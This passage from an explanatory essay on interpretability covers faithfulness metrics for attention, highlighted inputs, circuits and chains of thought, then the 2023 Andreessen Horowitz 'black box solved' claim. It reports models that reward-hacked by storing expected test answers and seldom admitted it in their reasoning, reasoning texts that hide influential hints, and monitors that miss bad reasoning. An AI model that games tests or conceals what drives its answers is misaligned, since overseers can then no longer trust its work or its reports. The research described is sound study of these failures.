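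- They trained whole systems to imitate the original's outputs while using different weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace set them text by text.
- They gave fixed weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it did the task.

The last test gave these F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

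| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention system | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From a system trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be useful to a second model even if the first model did not rely on it in the way its attention map suggests, so this test does not establish faithfulness either.

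Much of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. If plausibility is enough, the alternative weights are irrelevant, and researchers should ask people what they find convincing. Jain and Wallace had said they were testing faithfulness, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it reasonable under that standard to ask whether other weights give the same prediction. They concluded that their own results should make anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention cautious. Jain and Wallace had conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. The two pairs still disagreed, more narrowly, about how easily one can find alternatives and whether they count if no trained system produces them.

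### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traced the arguments in the two attention papers to different unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace mainly assumed that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. A third assumption, common in work on heat maps, is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg endorsed none of the three assumptions.

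Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to know already how the model reasoned, and then they would not need the explanation. They also rejected testing faithfulness by measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation could do harm in court, where a judge might take it for the model's actual reasoning behind a reoffending score.

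Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a critic can always find one. Measuring degrees of faithfulness is sensible, but it requires a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the choice of scale to others.

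### Two ways to score a highlighted text

The usual scales come from perturbation tests, which alter the input and watch the output. Suppose an explanation highlights a set of words R in an input x, and s is the model's score for its original answer. Jay DeYoung and colleagues used two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

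A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even in simple cases. If a review contains "terrible" twice and either one is enough for a negative verdict, highlighting only one gives perfect sufficiency. But its comprehensiveness is 0, because the other "terrible" still produces the negative verdict after the highlighted one is removed.

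They can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four input features and a full score of 20:

| Highlighted features | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
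| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness. For the first row, sufficiency depends on the model's output on features 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness depends on its output on features 1 and 4. These are different inputs, and the model need not treat them consistently.

Another measure is whether an explanation predicts the effect of each small change. In the same model, removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. An explanation that lists exactly those numbers is perfect by this measure. But its top two features, 1 and 2, do worse than both pairs in the table on sufficiency (19) and comprehensiveness (14).

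### Circuit faithfulness

Researchers who study circuits run a similar test inside the model. They keep the circuit's components working, disable the rest, and see how much of the behaviour survives. A common measure of behaviour is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right word minus its raw score for a wrong one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness in the usual way:

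$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the full model's result, m(C) is the result with only the circuit working, and m(∅) is the result with everything disabled. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.5 and the disabled baseline 0.5, then

$$F(C) = \frac{3.5 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{3.0}{3.5} \approx 85.7\%$$

Some researchers do not subtract the baseline. The same circuit then scores 3.5/4.0, or 87.5%, and a circuit with no components scores 12.5%. Such details can decide whether a circuit is called faithful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%. With the baseline subtracted, the circuit above just passes at 85.7%, but it would score 83.3% and fail if another way of disabling the model raised the baseline to 1.0 without changing the other results.

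Disabling (ablating) a component can mean setting its output to zero, replacing it with an average over many texts, or swapping in its value from another text. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six such choices and found that seven earlier studies had each combined them differently. They then retested the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for completing sentences about Mary and John, for which Wang's team had reported a faithfulness score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, and some other combinations gave scores below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the disabled parts had been reducing that preference.

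A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by computing the percentages first.

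They also showed that a model may have no correct circuit until someone chooses an ablation. They used a tiny model compiled from a written program, so its workings were already known. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every text. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include it, but swapping in the value from another text changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out. Three automated methods had seemed unable to find the right circuit in this model, but only because they used swaps while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When the reference circuit assumed the same ablation as the methods, all three found it perfectly.

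Later papers still differ in how they measure faithfulness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the distance between the circuit's predictions and the model's, so 0 is the best score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the formula above, but leaves all attention heads and the early layers on when testing the circuit and switches them off for the baseline. Part of the circuit's score may therefore come from components outside the circuit.

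*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. Mahale had regulators in mind, because the EU's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves, and 73.2% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

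Some of that disagreement is only about size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about location, which seems the fairer figure for anyone who wants to know where the behaviour comes from. Randomly chosen circuits of the same size disagreed more often (38%), so the searches did better than chance. The study covers one small model and one task. Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions on six tasks in five models whether they ablated with zeros or with averages.

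### Why a working circuit may not be the model's own

A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled, but the intact model may produce it differently. Suppose a model computes the value 4.0 by two separate routes and outputs the larger result. With a baseline of 0, either route alone scores 100%, and removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Neither score shows that the model has two routes or how it combines them.

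Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that several explanations often fit the same network, at least when it is small enough to check completely. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit in it. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error. A given circuit also had several incompatible interpretations, each assigning different logical operations to the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues add that people who only want to predict or control the model may not need a unique explanation.

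One way to strengthen a test that keeps only the circuit is to also remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) recommends this because other components may compensate for a missing circuit. The two tests can give very different results. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of attention heads preserved accuracy better than the paper's main circuit in several languages when everything else was set to zero, but removing those heads did much less damage than removing the main circuit.

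Removal also has a weakness as a test, because a circuit whose removal damages a task may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani found that when they built circuits from attention heads and whole layers of neurons, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. With one search method, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task also overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56).

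The word "fidelity" already described how well one model imitates another's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg explained that fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions also reason the same way. Méloux and colleagues' results contradict that assumption for circuits. Calling a circuit "faithful" because it passes 85% is therefore a drift in meaning, since the word no longer requires a correct account of how the model works. Patching can mislead in a similar way, as the dispute over the "interpretability illusion" showed. Some researchers do distinguish good scores from faithfulness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports good scores when activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages, but adds that its circuits are "not fully faithful" by causal scrubbing, a stricter test of whether the proposed explanation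 fits the computation.

### One standard or several

Shanklin and colleagues argued that the competing measures of faithfulness for highlighted inputs share one standard of accuracy. They rewrote eight measures in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to try, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. On their account, every measure tests whether a claim about the model's behaviour is true, but different measures test different claims. Highlighting some words could mean that the model's answer depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce the answer, which sufficiency tests. The general idea of faithfulness does not determine which claim is meant, so people have to decide based on the explanation's purpose.

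Their main case is the notice in which American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed taking the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's, dividing it among the factors, and reporting the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. The notice reports the largest shares accurately, but correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

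*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is better evidence that papers use terms inconsistently than that "faithful" names several concepts. The survey found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. What one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. But the survey groups measures of faithfulness under one idea, which is capturing the model's true decision-making process.

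For highlighted inputs, Shanklin and colleagues make the better case. But their common form admits only measures that compare the model's outputs on original and altered inputs, so some of the agreement they find comes from this selection. They leave out the reasoning text that language models write and tests that intervene on the model itself, including every circuit test.

They also say there would be a real conflict between concepts if one side called an explanation faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it, and the other when removing the highlighted features lowers the score. Once circuits are included, "faithful" covers both ideas. Méloux and colleagues searched a small network and found many circuits that match its outputs perfectly but are incompatible as accounts of its internal computation.

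## Faithful chains of thought: how the rate depends on the test

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. If the account is correct, people can read it to catch a model that is cheating or relying on something it should ignore. As with attention maps, researchers have only indirect tests of whether the account is correct.

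### Planting a hint

The best-known test has three steps:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers A.
2. They ask again and add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is wrong.
3. If the model now answers B, they check whether its reasoning text admits that the hint played a part.

The "faithfulness rate" is the share of changed answers whose text contains such an admission.

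Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They put biased examples in the prompt, for instance examples where the positions of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written explanations gave other reasons, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by James Chua and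 Owain Evans, found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other language models.

A model that passes has disclosed one influence, which the researchers planted. The rest of its text may still be wrong, and it may omit influences that nobody planted. A model that fails has left out something that changed its answer, but researchers disagree about whether that omission makes the text unfaithful.

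### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham's team, mostly at Anthropic, changed the reasoning text instead of the question. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and made four kinds of change:

- They cut the text short and asked for an answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the text changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time.
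- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its text, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over giving no text, so the extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps.
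- They reworded the start of the text. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

If cutting or corrupting the text changes the answer, the answer depends on the text, but the text may still be misleading. Suppose a model leans towards B because of the professor, writes a one-sided argument for B, and then answers from that argument. Corrupting the argument would change the answer, so the text would pass the test even though it never mentions the professor.

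A reasoning text can also fail a test and still describe the model's reasoning accurately. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning text. The text may have described the same reasoning that the model could do without writing it down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

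They are less careful in their summary, where they write that larger, more capable models "produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks we study". Their evidence is that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. This shows that the larger model depended less on its written reasoning, perhaps because it could already answer the questions without it, but not that it described its reasoning less accurately.

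Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself, training it to forget the content of one reasoning step and then checking whether its answer changed. They count the whole text as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer. This rule is lenient, since a text with one important step and five irrelevant ones would pass.

### One set of texts, three faithfulness rates

Even researchers who agree to use hints have to decide what counts as admitting them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters. The experiment, from March 2026, used 498 questions, five kinds of hint and 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and had three classifiers judge the same reasoning texts:

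- A pattern matcher searched for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested".
- A pipeline used the same patterns, then had three language models vote on any text without a match.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and not just something the text mentioned in passing.

The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the pattern matcher, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The pattern matcher's rate is uncertain, because the paper's figures for the separate kinds of hint imply about 82%. The other two rates are consistent with their breakdowns:

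| Kind of hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Information about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |

For hints that gave somebody's opinion, the pipeline classified 883 texts as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened for 2 texts. Random errors would tend to go in both directions. The two classifiers' agreement score was 0.06 for these hints, barely above chance, and 0.42 for hints about the grader.

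The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third, while Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the pipeline and 74.8% under Claude Sonnet 4. The texts were identical, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the classifiers. The gap between either figure and the 39% from Chen's team is harder to interpret, because that team also used a version of Claude Sonnet as the judge but with different prompts and a different version of DeepSeek-R1.

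### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young gives an example of a text that the classifiers label differently. It begins "The professor suggested answer B", reports a careful analysis of chemical properties, and ends "I also arrive at B". The pattern matcher detects the mention of the professor and labels the text faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 labels it unfaithful, because the text presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer.

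Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for this test, though. The model gave a different answer until the professor appeared, so the claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The text mentions the real influence only in a denial that it mattered. Calling every mention "faithful" therefore drifts from the word's meaning.

The stricter classifier can also be too lenient. In another text, answer D "appears most consistent with the expected format". Claude Sonnet 4 classified "expected format" as an indirect reference to the hint, which was in data attached to the question. A reader who did not know about the hint would learn very little from that phrase.

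No person labelled these texts, so the experiment shows that the classifiers disagree but not how often each is right. Young recommends that researchers publish their classifier's instructions, use at least two classifiers, and report a range. That would be cheap, since judging all 10,276 texts with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $48.99.

The rate also depends on where researchers look. In Young's companion study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed. Young suggests that models "internally recognize" the hint and then suppress it. But the search covered only written text, and a final answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning.

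### Measuring the flow of information

Hint tests require a new trick for each situation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for measures that would work on any task. They treat a response as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, on their account, the information that determines the answer passes from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P to A. They set three requirements:

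- Sufficiency: the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once someone has the text, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint in the prompt fails the completeness requirement, because someone who sees the prompt can predict the answer better than someone who sees only the reasoning. The reasoning could still meet the other two requirements.

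One measure of necessity blocks the model from using its reasoning text when it answers, and compares the result with normal operation:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

This measure is 0 if blocking the text doesn't change the probabilities of the answers, and it grows as the difference between the probabilities with and without the text grows. If the model gives B a probability of 0.9 with its text and 0.3 without it, the text made the model more likely to answer B.

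Jia and colleagues checked their measures by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each text acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's texts did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good measure should rank Qwen higher. The sufficiency measure and two gradient-based measures did. The necessity measure above ranked DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin.

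Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is biased and unreliable on its own. It may also be correctly measuring something else, namely whether the model needed the text to reach its answer. Suppose a model writes "the professor says B, so I choose B". If the researchers block that sentence, the model can still read the professor's opinion in the prompt and choose B. The sentence honestly explains the choice but was not needed to make it, so it would score well on disclosure and badly on necessity.

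The check is also weak. It ranks only two models, so a worthless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. The order it treats as correct also came from language models judging acknowledgments, and that kind of judgment varied a lot in Young's experiment.

### Training for one measure and testing on others

If the tests all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with two sets of questions. For each question they generated several reasoning texts, scored them on one measure, and trained the model towards the best-scoring text. The measures were Lanham's four changes and the forgetting test.

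Training on one of Lanham's measures improved the score on the forgetting test in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the forgetting test improved measures based on the text or the input in 47 of 55 cases, so these tests seem to have something in common.

Lanham's four measures agreed less well with each other. Training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with about 36 expected by chance. Training models to respond to inserted mistakes worsened their results on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. The answer should change after a mistake but stay the same after a rewording, so a model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its text will improve on the mistake test and may get worse on the rewording test.

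Sun and colleagues left out hint tests, citing Young's finding that the results depend on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint. They also say they measured whether the tests agree, not whether any of them is valid.

Jia and colleagues got more uniform results when they changed the training method. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected answers in a table. After ordinary training, they almost never mentioned the table in their reasoning. They mentioned it much more often after training with a method that lets only the reasoning text directly shape what the model learns, and the measures of sufficiency and completeness also improved. The models still cheated, but someone reading their reasoning was more likely to notice.

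### Unfaithful or incomplete

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 report by Fazl Barez and colleagues, found that roughly a quarter of the papers it surveyed on chains of thought treated them as evidence that a model is interpretable. Barez and colleagues objected because a coherent chain of thought may still misdescribe the model's reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that much of the evidence against chains of thought comes from hint tests, which count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts at once, and any short text must omit most of it. In their experiments with three small models, hint tests classed at least 80% of chains of thought as unfaithful, but many of those passed other tests. For one model, making it forget a reasoning step changed its answer in at least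 half of the cases where they could apply that test.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 responses for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in the question's data or formatting. They take the rise as a sign that the responses that didn't mention the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

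This does not follow. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A model that leaves out the hint seven times out of eight would therefore produce nearly the same result. Someone who reads a single response is still unlikely to learn about the hint.

Their better argument is that a hint can change which facts the model writes down, and those facts can then change its answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the text in this way even when the text never mentions the hint. Such a text helps produce the answer rather than merely justifying it afterward. But readers still can't learn from it why the model chose those facts, which someone checking for bias would want to know.

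The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they credit Barez's team with recognising that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring. Both teams want researchers to check chains of thought with causal tests.

### Monitorability

A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads a model's output to catch a particular kind of behaviour, may not need a complete explanation. If a model writes that it will store the expected answers in a table, a monitor can catch the cheating even if the rest of the text is wrong. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be very informative to a monitor despite being unfaithful. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that "monitorability", not faithfulness, is the property that matters for monitoring a model while it runs.

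In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if, on new cases, a monitor of that class detects it from the reasoning or response more accurately than a baseline does. They use two experiments to illustrate how this differs from faithfulness.

In one study, three language models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in code. They saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, they chose the right label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by labelling everything "correct". All three accepted an analysis claiming that text containing a hidden end marker would overflow the program's memory. The overflow was impossible because the functions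 that measured and copied the text all stopped at that marker. Even when a chain of thought accurately describes a model's reasoning, a monitor can fail to notice that the reasoning is bad.

In the other experiment, a monitor had to detect when a false appeal to an expert had changed a model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but it had been given the correct answer, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning text was unnecessary, yet they still count the result in their sample report as support for using the monitor on similar cases. A university trying to catch such errors would not usually have an answer key to give the monitor.

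The monitor was excellent compared with guessing but added nothing to checking the final answer, which shows how much the definition depends on the baseline. A claim about monitoring chains of thought needs a baseline that has everything except the chain of thought.

Other researchers define faithfulness differently. According to Li and colleagues, Austin Meek's team combines faithfulness and verbosity into a single monitorability score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) keeps faithfulness and monitorability separate. It measures faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps a predictor guess the model's answer to a similar question. It measures monitorability by how well a monitor that reads only the reasoning detects whether something influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced answers the monitor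 catches, multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

"Monitorability" is better defined than "faithfulness" in one important respect. Researchers who plant an influence can see whether the answer changed, so they can count a monitor's successes and false alarms without deciding how much a sentence about a professor mattered. They cannot get this count from Young's rates, which cover only answers that a hint changed. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mention of a professor would do well on those cases but might be useless on the rest.

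The claim "this model is monitorable" is incomplete, just as "this program is verified" is incomplete without a specification. The reader needs to know which behaviour the monitor looks for, what it can see and what the baseline is. The result also depends on the monitor, and Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors than the ones they used. A better monitor can therefore make a chain of thought monitorable without making it more faithful.

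## The 2023 claim that the black box problem was resolved

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden in an open letter that the black box problem had been resolved. Advocates of AI safety guidelines often call AI models "black boxes", the firm wrote, because the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm made the same claim to the UK Parliament and at a US Senate forum. One of its partners and one of the letter's signatories later admitted that the claim was false. Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how to test an explanation of a model's answer.

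### The letter, the evidence and the statement

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to the Press Herald, the order set out a plan for the government to develop guidelines for testing and approving AI models, and critics feared such rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Andreessen Horowitz published its letter on 3 November. Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he signed the letter, wrote that day in *Open Source AI* (2023) that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify.

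The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who was then head of AI research at Meta. The chief executives of Replit, Mistral and Shopify also signed.

The firm also sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee that was studying large language models, but sources differ on when. The trade association techUK reports that the committee invited evidence between July and September 2023, while the If Anyone Builds It page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* places the submission after the letter. That page accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so they firmly oppose the firm's side in the debate about regulation.

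Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, wrote in a statement to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved" the black box problem (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The participants listed by Senator Schumer's office also included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about AI. Either may have objected at the forum, but the senators kept cameras out, so there is no footage to check.

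Andreessen Horowitz reused much of its text. Casado told the Senate that "America's place as a technological beacon" was a matter of national security, and extracts from the firm's written evidence to the Lords contain the same point about "the U.K.'s place as a technological beacon". The black box claim probably reached three audiences because it was in a shared draft, so its repetition does not show that anyone checked it for each audience.

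### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado used the claim to argue against restrictions on open-source AI. He wrote that thousands or even millions of people read open-source code and find its flaws quickly, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

Casado's argument is reasonable for ordinary software, because a programmer can read a line of code and work out what it does. But the code that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set by training. Anyone can download those numbers if the model is open, but reading them reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave, no matter how many people do it. The argument therefore needed the premise that somebody had found a way to understand the numbers, and the black box claim supplied it.

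He could have made a weaker argument without claiming that the black box problem was resolved. Outside researchers can run experiments on open models that a company might not allow on a closed one, including many of the patching and chain-of-thought experiments described above. This is a reason to keep models open while the problem remains unsolved, but it does not make regulation unnecessary.

### What researchers could do at the time

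Anthropic had publicised one of the best-known recent advances in October 2023. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a small one-layer transformer, whereas even GPT-2 Small has 12 layers.

A demonstration from late 2024 better illustrates the progress made by about a year after the letter. Many language models answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position inside an 8-billion-parameter model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the first model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model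 answered correctly.

This is causal evidence, because intervening on the model changed its answer. But it concerns one mistake and does not show how the model compares numbers correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but pointed out that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts the model with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained every number in the machine.

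### Nanda, Casado and Carmack

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". He said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". His comments appear in *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely that attacks the firm's lobbying.

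Later publications support him on the science. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other organisations published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what the field had yet to solve. They included Nanda and Stephen Casper, who often disagrees with other interpretability researchers about how useful their work is.

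Casado admitted under questioning that the claim was untrue. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Lovely publicised both admissions in June 2024. Carmack's answer suggests that the letter's famous signatories supported its general aim but may not have assessed each sentence.

### Whether either government received a correction

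According to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have tried to correct the record with either government. They may have done so privately, but the public documents do not contain a correction. The copy of Casado's statement on Senator Schumer's website has the original sentence and no note. According to *Lies and deception*, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after he had retracted it, and neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment for the article.

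Casado had a good opportunity to correct the black box claim in March 2024, when he interviewed Todd Young, one of the four senators who hosted the forums. In the transcript, *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024), Young asks the audience to help colleagues who have "superficial views" of AI, and Casado wonders whether some people's fears come from "a lack of literacy". Neither mentions the claim. Casado may not yet have accepted that it was wrong, so the interview shows only that he did not correct it there.

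A correction in June 2024 would also have come late. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) had published its report in February. The senators had finished their forums in autumn 2023 and released the roadmap based on them in May 2024.

It is unclear whether the claim influenced anybody. The U.S. Senate roadmap lists a separate forum on transparency and explainability, so senators had another chance to hear about the problem. Young said that colleagues came away from the forums wanting regulation with "a light touch", which he attributed to everything they had heard. The firm wanted roughly the same thing, but many other participants had argued for it too.

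### Casper's complaint and the replies

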